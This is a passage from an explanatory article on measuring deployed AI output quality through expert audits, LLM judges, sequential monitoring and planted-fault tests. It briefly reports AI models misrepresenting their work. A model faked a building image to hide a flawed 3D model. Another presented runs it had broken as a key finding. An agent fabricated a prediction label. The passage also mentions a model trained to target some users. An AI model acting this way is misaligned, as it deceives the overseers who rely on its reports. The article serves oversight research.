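Weighting cannot correct for outputs that could not be selected. If some customers' contracts forbid anyone to read their conversations, the audit covers only the other customers, and the operator has to assume that the two groups are alike. The operator must also know which group to oversample. In the experiment where a model learned in training to target 2% of its users, the trait that set those users apart could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

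### How far experts agree

Because the sample is random, the share of sampled outputs that the experts rate as good is an unbiased estimate of the share they would rate as good if they reviewed every output. The share from a full review would match the true share of good outputs only if the experts made no mistakes or their mistakes canceled out.

Experts also make mistakes, so they have their own values of s and f. Suppose they miss 20% of bad answers and wrongly fail 5% of good ones. When 10% of answers are bad, they will report 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%. When 15% are bad, they will report 16.25%, so a 5-point rise looks like 3.75 points. More audits would reduce the sampling error in these figures but would not correct the bias. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

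Researchers can at least measure how often experts agree with one another. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 model-written research proposals. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig et al. measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

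Before discussion, agreement was 53%, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not improve it. Afterwards, agreement was 49% across all confidence levels, though it reached 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on the resulting 92 pairs was 77%.

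Even that figure depends on the method. In many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. Agreement was 83% when the same outside researcher had scored both, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

The filtering makes sense for a benchmark, whose builders can choose which questions to include, but in an audit it would make the sample no longer random. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion carried strong confidence. An operator who kept only confident verdicts would learn the error rate for outputs that are easy to judge, which probably don't include those with subtle faults that users also miss. It is better to keep every sampled output, record uncertain verdicts as uncertain, and calculate the error rate twice, first counting all the uncertain outputs as good and then counting them all as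 bad.

Agreement also differs from accuracy. If each researcher had the same probability r of picking the better proposal, and their mistakes were independent, two of them would agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 77% would then mean each was right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. If the researchers shared a mistaken belief, they could agree much more often and still be wrong.

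Judging from the recorded discussions, better procedures could remove some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading or a literature search would fix those. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work in practice, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability. In those cases there may be no single correct verdict for an audit to find.

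Research proposals are an extreme case, and experts checking whether an assistant issued the right refund should agree far more often. But a high rate of agreement can mislead when most outputs are good. Suppose two experts grade the same 400 answers and each fails 40, but they have only 20 failures in common. They agree on 360 answers, or 90%, but on only a third of the 60 answers that at least one of them failed.

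Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert handed out the same number of passes and failures at random. Here pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a real example with two language models that were screening research papers. They agreed 85% of the time on one screening question, but because 77% of papers passed, κ was only 0.46. A different correction, Gwet's AC1, put the same agreement at 0.79. Since the corrections can differ this much, it is worth reporting the plain count of how often both graders failed the same output.

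An audit can collect this information with little extra work by having two experts grade part of the sample independently before they agree on a joint verdict. *EmbodiSafety* used this procedure, and its agreement figure comes from the initial judgements. Experts should also not see whether the user accepted the output, which could sway them and make s and f look further apart than they are. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a similar precaution in an OpenAI test, where experts graded professional tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had done them.

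### Limited time and hidden faults

The researchers in *TASTE* had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A commenter objected that the set-up didn't provide enough resources for a considered opinion.

An operator with a fixed budget has to choose between many quick audits and fewer careful ones. In 200 hours, experts could do 400 audits of 30 minutes each or 2,000 of six minutes each. Suppose 10% of answers are bad, a careful audit catches them all, and a quick one catches half. The careful audits would put the rate of bad answers at 10% ± 2.9 points. The quick ones would put it at 5% ± 1 point, a narrower range that doesn't contain the true rate. Quick audits are still useful for detecting changes if they catch a steady proportion of bad answers, but the operator would need some careful audits to check that.

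More time doesn't help if the fault isn't in the material the expert has, as when a transcript leaves out the agent's tool calls.

In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI work on 240 freelance projects with work by paid professionals. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an appealing picture of a building while its actual 3D model remained flawed, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Catching the fake requires opening the 3D project and inspecting its geometry, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Even a large panel of architects could have unanimously approved the work if they had looked only at the picture. An audit budget for such outputs has to cover the right software and someone who can use it.

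### When the experts' standard drifts

Comparing this quarter's audit with last quarter's assumes that the experts grade the same way in both. The experts in the earlier example wrongly fail 5% of good answers and miss 20% of bad ones. If the share of bad answers rises from 10% to 15%, but the experts have grown used to the assistant's style and now miss 40% of bad answers, they will report that 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 13.25% of answers are bad, compared with 12.5% before. The reported share barely rises, although the true share has risen by half.

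Something like this may have happened to the code reviewers who approved more of the agents' pull requests as they gained experience. Expertise can also decay, and Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding needed to find errors.

To check whether the experts' grading has drifted, the operator can mix old outputs into each new batch without telling the experts which they are. The old outputs should include many bad ones. In a random set of 200 outputs with 20 bad, the experts in this example would fail 25 at first and 21 later, a difference too small to trust. In a set of 100 bad outputs, they would catch 80 at first and 60 later, a much clearer drop.

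Experts who regrade an old answer may change their verdict without having become less strict, because an answer that was correct last year may now be wrong. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, call this concept drift: the same input now calls for a different output. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a web shop. When a competitor launches a product for young people, browsing habits that once indicated a loyal young customer no longer do. Experts regrading old outputs therefore need to know the date of each original answer and judge it by what was true then. The dates need not reveal which outputs are being regraded if new batches also contain other answers from a range of dates.

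### An audit that separated two models

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results with the rubrics they would apply to a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, and that Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if a human employee had handed it in.

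One example shows why the graders needed to know the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failed runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have mistaken this for an interesting result.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were level on Epoch's index of benchmark results (also noted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*), so a company choosing on the index alone would have had no reason to prefer either. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra did clearly worse than Fable 5.2 on the real tasks.

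A small set of tasks cannot measure such a gap precisely. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 11 tasks of the October round would leave a 95% margin of about ±17 points. Epoch also chose its tasks instead of drawing them at random from all its staff's work. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from that round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That is reasonable for a test of what AI still cannot do, but the resulting average covers the harder part of the work and gives little basis for estimating the error rate across all of it.

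The result also depended on how Epoch scored the work. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, so a pass-or-fail audit would have scored both leaders at zero. An operator faces a similar choice in defining a bad output, and needs to settle it before the experts start grading. If almost every output fails or almost every output passes, the audit figure may not change when quality does.

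## Combining expert audits with cheap automatic scores

With 400 audits, the operator of the example assistant can measure a 10% share of bad answers to within about 2.9 percentage points. An LLM judge could grade all 100,000 of the week's answers for much less than the experts cost. At the prices Li (2026) reports in *Who Drifted*, grading them would cost about $156 with a strong judge and $20 with a cheaper one, if the texts were short. The judge makes mistakes, so its count of bad answers can't replace the audit, but the operator can use it to make the audit's estimate more precise.

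### Correcting the judge's count

Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and it has three steps:

1. The judge grades every answer. Suppose it flags 6% of the 100,000 as bad.
2. Experts audit a random 400 of the same answers. They find that 40 are bad (10%), while the judge flagged 26 of the 400 (6.5%). On this sample, the judge's count is 3.5 points too low.
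3. The operator adds the 3.5 points to the judge's overall count, which gives an estimate of 9.5%.

The estimate is lower than the experts' 10% because the judge flagged a slightly higher share of answers in the sample than in the whole week. The sample therefore probably also had a slightly higher share of bad answers, and the method adjusts for that.

The estimate is J + (E − j), where J is the judge's rate on all answers, j is its rate on the audited ones, and E is the experts' rate on the audited ones. Over repeated random samples, j averages out to J, so the two cancel and the estimate averages out to the rate experts would find if they graded everything, however bad the judge is.

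The margin depends mainly on how often the judge and the experts differ. Here they differ on 22 of the 400 answers (5.5%): the judge missed 18 bad answers (4.5%) and wrongly flagged 4 good ones (1%). If D is the share on which they differ, b is the average correction and n is the number of audits, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √((D − b²) / n)

With D = 0.055, b = 0.035 and n = 400, this is ±2.3 points, compared with ±2.9 for the audits alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the full formula for a yes-or-no judge. That formula has another term for chance variation in the judge's overall count, which is negligible with 100,000 graded answers.

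Without the judge, experts would need to audit about 670 answers to reach ±2.3 points, so the judge saves about 270 audits, even though it missed nearly half of the bad answers in the sample. But *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can save at most half of the labels. An operator whose assistant runs on one of the best available models may not have a more accurate judge.

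### What happens when the judge is poor

Suppose the judge flags 20% of answers at random. In a typical sample, it would flag 20% and the experts 10%, so the correction would be −10 points and the estimate would still be 10%. But the judge and the experts would now differ on 26% of answers, and the margin of error would grow to ±4.9 points, wider than if the operator had used the expert audits alone.

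*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, w. The estimate becomes E + w·(J − j). A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the experts' verdicts. The best weight is roughly the covariance between the experts' and the judge's verdicts (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. It is zero for the random judge and about 0.8 for the judge in the first example, which moves that example's estimate to 9.6% and its margin to ±2.2 points.

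User acceptance can also serve as the automatic score, with each rejection counting as a flag. In World A, where 20% of answers are bad, the best weight for this score is 0.5, and acceptance data would make 400 audits about as precise as 530 audits alone. In World B, where users accept far more bad answers, the best weight falls to about 0.38, and the 400 audits would be only about as precise as 440. The estimate stays centred on the true share of bad answers in both worlds, so acceptance can make an audit slightly more precise even though it can't measure quality by itself.

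The operator has to estimate the weight from the audited answers, and this estimate is unreliable when there are few of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that does not report corrected results from fewer than 15 human labels. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with biased and noisy judges, the software's false-positive rates stayed close to the intended level.

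The correction must also be calculated for the same version of the judge that produced the overall count. If the provider updates the judge and it begins flagging 9% of the same answers, an operator who still adds last month's 3.5 points will report 12.5% and wrongly conclude that quality fell. Fresh audits would correct for the update. Li also suggests having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labelled items, so that any change in the scores must come from the judge.

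Another approach is to estimate the judge's own values of s and f and solve the acceptance formula for q. This requires dividing by s − f, so small estimation errors become large errors in q when the judge accepts good and bad answers at similar rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated how many human labels this approach would need if the operator divided them ideally between good and bad answers. It needed fewer labels than plain random auditing for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

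Their results also show that a judge's accuracy can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it in this way would take four times as many labels as auditing directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

### Checking the results every week

The margins so far assume that the operator looks at the results once. If the operator instead audits a new sample every week and tests it with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Testing a running total of all audits makes false alarms build up more slowly, because successive results overlap, but an operator who keeps testing will eventually get one.

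Li measured the effect for the common practice of repeating a test on a rolling window of recent data whenever a new observation arrives. The test compared an LLM judge with human labels, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed.

Anytime-valid bounds keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the operator looks. One way to construct them is to treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the operator wants to know whether more than 10% of answers are bad. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the share is above 10%. Each bad answer doubles the gambler's money, and each good answer reduces it by a ninth. If exactly 10% of answers are bad, the bets are fair, because each one multiplies the money on average by 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1, and if fewer are bad, the gambler tends to lose.

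The operator raises an alarm when the gambler has $20. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would finish with more than $1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. This is Ville's inequality, and it limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor runs. If 20% of answers are actually bad, the gambler reaches $20 after about 70 audits on average. When the operator also has a judge, each bet can use the corrected estimate instead of the expert's verdict alone.

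This protection widens the interval. In simulations from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an interval computed once, after 10,000 items, was 3.4 points wide, while the anytime-valid interval at the same point was about 5.4 points wide. Narrowing the anytime-valid interval to 3.4 points would take roughly two and a half times as many audits.

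### An alarm for lasting declines

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine the judge's scores with anytime-valid bounds in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Before release, the operator computes U₀, an upper bound on the model's normal error rate. After release, the operator keeps updating Lₜ, an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. The monitor raises an alarm when

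Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance

If U₀ is 11% and the operator tolerates a rise of 2 points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound Lₜ passes 13%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chance that U₀ is too low plus the chance that Lₜ is ever too high. This guarantee requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy or how the inputs change, but the operator needs some expert labels at every step.

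In their language-model experiment, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 that only another language model had labelled. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, and at step 280 the model's average error rate passed the permitted limit. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the same kind of monitor using only the true labels.

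The judge therefore modestly shortened the delay after the limit was crossed, from about 250 steps to 220. Better judges helped more. With the judge's weight tuned to past data, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. However, corrected scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and this wider range loosens the bounds. The judge has to reduce the noise enough to make up for that.

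The main experiments allowed a total false-alarm chance of up to 25%. Many operators would want a lower limit, which would delay the alarms.

A single alarm for the whole service can also miss a decline in one topic. Li simulated such a decline with a cheap judge whose scores did not reflect it and a strong judge that graded only some of the answers. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline, even when the strong judge graded 30% of answers. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates. The separate tests have to share one false-alarm limit, so each needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

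### Which answers to audit

When an operator audits answers uniformly at random, much of the budget goes to answers whose verdict was already clear. The operator can instead sample answers with less certain verdicts at a higher probability and use inverse-probability weighting to keep the estimate unbiased.

For a fixed audit budget, the quality estimate is most precise when each answer's chance of being audited is proportional to the standard deviation of the expert's verdict, given what the operator knows beforehand. If an answer has probability p of being bad, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 for an answer that is equally likely to be good or bad and about 0.1 for one with a 1% chance of being bad, so the first should be about five times as likely to be audited.

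Gao and colleagues estimate these probabilities as the labels arrive. They train a statistical model on earlier audits to predict the human verdict from the judges' scores and other features of the item, then audit items more often when their verdicts are hard to predict. In a simulation with three judges, this method needed an average of 620 human labels to produce an anytime-valid interval 10 points wide, compared with 880 for prediction-powered inference with uniform random auditing.

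Most of that saving probably came from using the judges' scores better, since the method also learns how to combine them. When Gao and colleagues kept the statistics the same and changed only how items were chosen, their rule needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing. Another adaptive method needed 1,121 labels in the main comparison, so choosing items adaptively can be worse than choosing uniformly.

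They also tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They estimated how often an LLM judge agreed with the human preferences, which was about 62% of the time. For an interval 10 points wide, their method needed about 870 labels, while the best competing method, which also chose items adaptively, needed about 1,100.

The guarantee holds even if the judges' errors are correlated. In one simulation, all three judges responded the wrong way to a hidden feature on the same 8% of items. The intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time, because the random audits included some of these items and the human labels corrected for the shared error. Relying on agreement among the judges would not have corrected it.

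In the simulation, sending experts the answers on which the judges disagreed gave a markedly less precise estimate than auditing answers uniformly at random. Auditing answers on which the judges were, on average, undecided was about as precise as uniform auditing. Both rules kept the estimate unbiased.

The value of an audit depends on how uncertain the expert's verdict is, which disagreement among the automatic judges does not directly measure. A rule that selects answers for audit by disagreement seldom selects those on which the judges agree. Each one it does select has to represent many others, so a single unexpected verdict changes the estimate a lot.

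Disagreement between judges can be a poor basis for choosing which answers to audit, even when it indicates bad answers. Suppose judges disagree on 10% of the example assistant's answers, and half of those answers are bad, compared with about 5.6% of the rest. Then 10% of all answers are bad. The table shows the margin of error for different ways of dividing 400 audits between the two groups, without further correction from the judges. A simple random sample of 400 would give a margin of ±2.9 points.

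| Audits of disputed answers | Audits of all other answers | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | ±2.6 |
| 78 | 322 | ±2.5 |
| 200 | 200 | ±2.9 |
| 320 | 80 | ±4.6 |

The best split makes disputed answers' share of the audits about twice their share of all answers. Giving them half of the audits removes the advantage over a simple random sample, and giving them most of the audits is much worse. Half of all bad answers are ones the judges agree on, and 80 audits are too few to count those bad answers precisely.

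The result from Gao and colleagues may exaggerate the problem. In their simulation, the feature that made human verdicts uncertain had little to do with the differences among the judges. On real data, judges may disagree more often about answers that experts also find difficult. The researchers did not test that rule on their real datasets.

Sending disputed items to experts makes more sense when the aim is to correct individual verdicts. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses human review this way, prioritizing comparisons where it is uncertain whether the judge agrees with people.

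A very accurate judge creates another problem for an operator who wants to stop auditing as soon as the evidence is clear. The rule that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget rarely audits answers the judge is confident about, so each one it does audit gets a large weight. If one of them were wrong, it could wipe out the gambler's money, so the gambler has to make small bets throughout, and evidence builds up slowly even if no such error appears. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, this rule needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their alternative sets a minimum audit probability for each item according to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction.

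Simpler designs can also reduce error. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few large groups that then received too few audits.

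### When to audit

An operator can also save labels by auditing less often when quality seems stable. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) compared three policies for buying expert labels in batches of 35. The first bought a batch at regular intervals. The second bought one only when an anomaly detector found an unusual change in the inputs or in the model's confidence. The third, MLDemon, started with regular batches and used those labels to estimate whether the detector's signal predicted changes in accuracy. If it did, MLDemon bought batches less often while the detector found no unusual change.

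They tested the policies on spam filtering, rain forecasts and face recognition during a simulated pandemic in which people increasingly wore masks. MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than regular auditing to track performance with the same accuracy. On the rain forecasts, the detector's signal was not reliable enough, so MLDemon requested labels at about the same rate as regular auditing.

Waiting for the detector before collecting labels was riskier. In the face-recognition test, that policy missed a gradual early decline and collected labels only near the end, when the number of masks rose sharply. A detector that monitors only inputs also cannot detect when the right answer to the same input has changed.

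MLDemon can use even fewer expert labels when the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above a minimum. If accuracy was recently 95% and the minimum is 80%, a slow decline would take a long time to reach the minimum. But the method's guarantees assume that accuracy changes gradually, and a new model version can change quality suddenly. An operator should therefore get a batch of expert labels after every release, whatever the detector shows.

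### What the combined estimate still depends on

Each answer's chance of an audit must still be known and above zero, because the judge's scores cannot correct for answers that experts never see. If experts never audit 2% of the answers, all of them bad, and the judge passes every one, the estimated error rate will be about 2 points too low, and the margin of error will not reflect this. Very small chances are also a problem because an answer with a 1-in-10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000 answers when it is drawn, so one unexpected verdict can move the week's estimate by 10 points.

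An average over the whole period since monitoring began also responds slowly. If 10% of answers were bad for 50 weeks and the share then jumped to 20%, the average would take 13 weeks to rise by 2 points, even if the operator knew every answer's true quality. With only 10 weeks of history, it would take three weeks. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting declines. An operator who needs a faster response can restart the average at each release, but must allow for the extra chance of a false alarm with each restart. Other monitors look directly for the moment of change, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they also trade off false alarms against delay.

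The method corrects the judge towards the human labels, whatever those labels measure. On Chatbot Arena, the labels are user preferences, so even a very narrow interval describes approval, not correctness. Expert verdicts can be biased too. In the earlier example, the experts reported 12.5% when the true share was 10%. If a judge copied all their verdicts, including the mistakes, the margin would shrink to about ±0.2 points around 12.5%.

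## Test items whose right answer is known

An operator doesn't need a new expert verdict on an output if it already knows the right answer to the question or has deliberately put a fault in the output. These two methods measure different things, though people often describe both as tests with known answers.

A known-answer prompt is a question the operator puts to the model whose correct answer is already known. For instance, the operator of the example assistant could ask it 200 questions about voter registration deadlines and compare the replies with the official dates. The share of correct replies measures output quality on those questions. No user sees the replies, so the test doesn't measure whether users would have noticed the mistakes.

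A planted fault is an output the operator has deliberately made wrong and shows to the people who normally accept or reject outputs. The share of planted faults they accept estimates f. The operator also shows them outputs it knows to be good, in the same way, and the share of those they accept estimates s. This test alone does not measure how often the model makes mistakes, because the operator chose the number of faults.

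Confusing the two designs can lead to serious mistakes, because known-answer prompts measure the model's accuracy and planted faults measure whether users catch errors. A model may answer 95% of known-answer prompts correctly while its users accept every error it makes. Users who catch 95% of planted faults may still be relying on a model that is wrong half the time.

### Recovering quality from acceptance

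With s and f in hand, the operator can solve the acceptance formula for the share of good outputs:

q = (a − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978.

The correction gives the right answer in both worlds, (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.80 in World A and (0.80 − 0.65) / (0.90 − 0.65) = 0.60 in World B.

The correction works only if f is up to date. An operator that measured f in World A and never repeated the test would still use 0.40 in World B and calculate q as 0.80, when it is actually 0.60. This is arguably worse than having no estimate, because the operator would believe it had checked the quality.

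A change in f this large is easy to detect. By the sample-size formula for audits, about 60 planted faults in each period are enough to detect a rise from 40% to 65% with 80% power. A precise estimate of q takes many more items. Its 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(Vₐ + q²·Vₛ + (1 − q)²·V_f) / (s − f)

where Vₐ, Vₛ and V_f are the variances of the estimates of a, s and f. The table shows the results for 400 planted faults and 400 known-good outputs.

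| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (a) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Known-good outputs accepted (s) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Planted faults accepted (f) | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| q calculated with the current f | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| q calculated with World A's f | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Margin from the 800 test items (points) | ±5.1 | ±10.3 |
| Margin from 400 expert audits (points) | ±3.9 | ±4.8 |

The margin doubles in World B mainly because s − f is half as large. If users accepted 90% of good outputs and 85% of bad ones, and q were 0.60, the same 800 items would leave a margin of about ±45 points. The correction is therefore least precise when s and f are close, which is when the operator most needs it. It would be useless in practice with raters like the customer-service panel, whose s and f were nearly equal.

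The margin formula multiplies the error in s by q and the error in f by 1 − q, so in World A, where 80% of outputs are good, a one-point error in s counts four times as much as a one-point error in f. The operator should therefore show more known-good outputs than planted faults. Known-good outputs also have the advantage of doing no harm.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have used planted faults for many years. In threat image projection, a computer inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who lets the bag through has accepted a bad output, so the share of projected threats that screeners miss corresponds to f.

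In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected threat images shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. The system aimed to project a threat image onto 2.9% of bags.

They first checked whether a screener's score measured anything stable. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them, with chance making up the rest. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

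k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to about 0.82. The formula closely matched the airport's data.

They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected threats. So the scores are useful for comparing screeners and following them over time, but they understate how often screeners miss real threats. An operator who used such a figure for f would overestimate q.

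One possible reason for the gap between results on projected threats and covert tests is that projected threats can look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 images and found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot. About one image in six had a visible flaw of this kind. They estimate that without these flaws, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Artificial appearance therefore probably explains little of the gap.

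Scores at the first airport rose over the four years. As more screeners came close to a perfect score, the test became worse at telling them apart, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the stored images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

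The airport's data also lacked an equivalent of s. The system kept only total counts of the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and screeners rejected many of those for other good reasons, such as too much liquid. A screener who rejected every bag would have a perfect detection rate. So would a user who rejected every output, so an operator needs known-good outputs as well as planted faults.

### Keeping the test secret

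People who recognise a test may work more carefully on it. The US Centers for Disease Control once compared announced and disguised tests in clinical laboratories. Most laboratories scored perfectly on the announced tests but at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones.

The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises tests of its analysts as ordinary casework. Its quality staff prepare evidence for which they know the right answer and submit it through the usual channels. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that they submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

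Disguising the test samples took work. The laboratory gave a gift card to any analyst who correctly reported a test sample, then asked how they had recognized it. Some toxicology analysts had noticed that the handwriting on the forms was neater than a police officer's, so the quality staff began filling in forms with their other hand. An operator could likewise reward reviewers who spot test items and ask how they recognized them.

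The correction would hardly change if reviewers recognised planted faults at about Houston's rate. If they recognised and rejected 6% of them and accepted 40% of the rest, the measured f would be 0.38 instead of 0.40, and the estimate of q in World A would be 0.81 instead of 0.80. If they recognised and rejected half, the estimate would be 0.86.

Models can also recognise test items, or learn the answers if the items enter their training data. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in scientific papers to test AI systems that review them. They reduced the risk by choosing papers that appeared after every tested model's training cutoff. An operator can keep its items private and retire them after a few uses, but someone must write and check each replacement.

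### Planted faults in AI-assisted work

Airport screeners look for a short list of objects. Faults in AI outputs are more varied, and two recent studies suggest that people miss many of them.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested experts using an LLM judge to rate teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed 34 of the judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis. The experts knew that the judge could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

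The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were correct. If anything short of disagreement counts as acceptance, f is 56% and s is 90%. The experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four.

These rates depend on which action counts as acceptance. The experts could also revise their own scores after seeing the judge's. They did so for 17% of ratings where the judge was right and 21% of those where the researchers had planted an error. An operator who recorded only revisions would have concluded that the experts could barely tell correct ratings from planted errors, although their stated agreement distinguished the two fairly well. The s and f used in the correction must therefore come from the same signal as a.

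Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a plan for a data analysis and a notebook with the resulting code, charts and text. Some participants were data scientists and others were designers, product managers or software engineers. The researchers had planted eight defects, and participants had to say what was wrong without using AI.

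Readers could find five of the defects in the wording of the plan or notebook, and between 5 and 14 people noticed each one. The most obvious was that an analysis of who had adopted an AI tool left out everyone who had not used it. Finding the other three required checking a claim against the evidence. Three people noticed that a chart's scale made tiny differences look large. Nobody noticed that the code skipped a cleaning step the text described, or that the write-up never mentioned that the analysis had found no relationship.

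The five visible defects were in both documents, so participants had two chances to find them. In the notebook alone, which contained all eight defects, participants caught 28% of the visible ones and 5% of those that required checking. The same people therefore had an f of 72% for one kind of fault and 95% for the other. To get a single f for the whole service, an operator has to plant different kinds of fault in their natural proportions, which an expert audit can provide.

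Participants also missed a fault that nobody had planted. In an earlier task, they used an AI agent to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the agent usually made up a label from some of the columns and then predicted that label from the same columns. The accuracy was therefore high but meaningless. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 had this flaw, and none of the participants who produced them noticed.

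### Faults that are too easy to find

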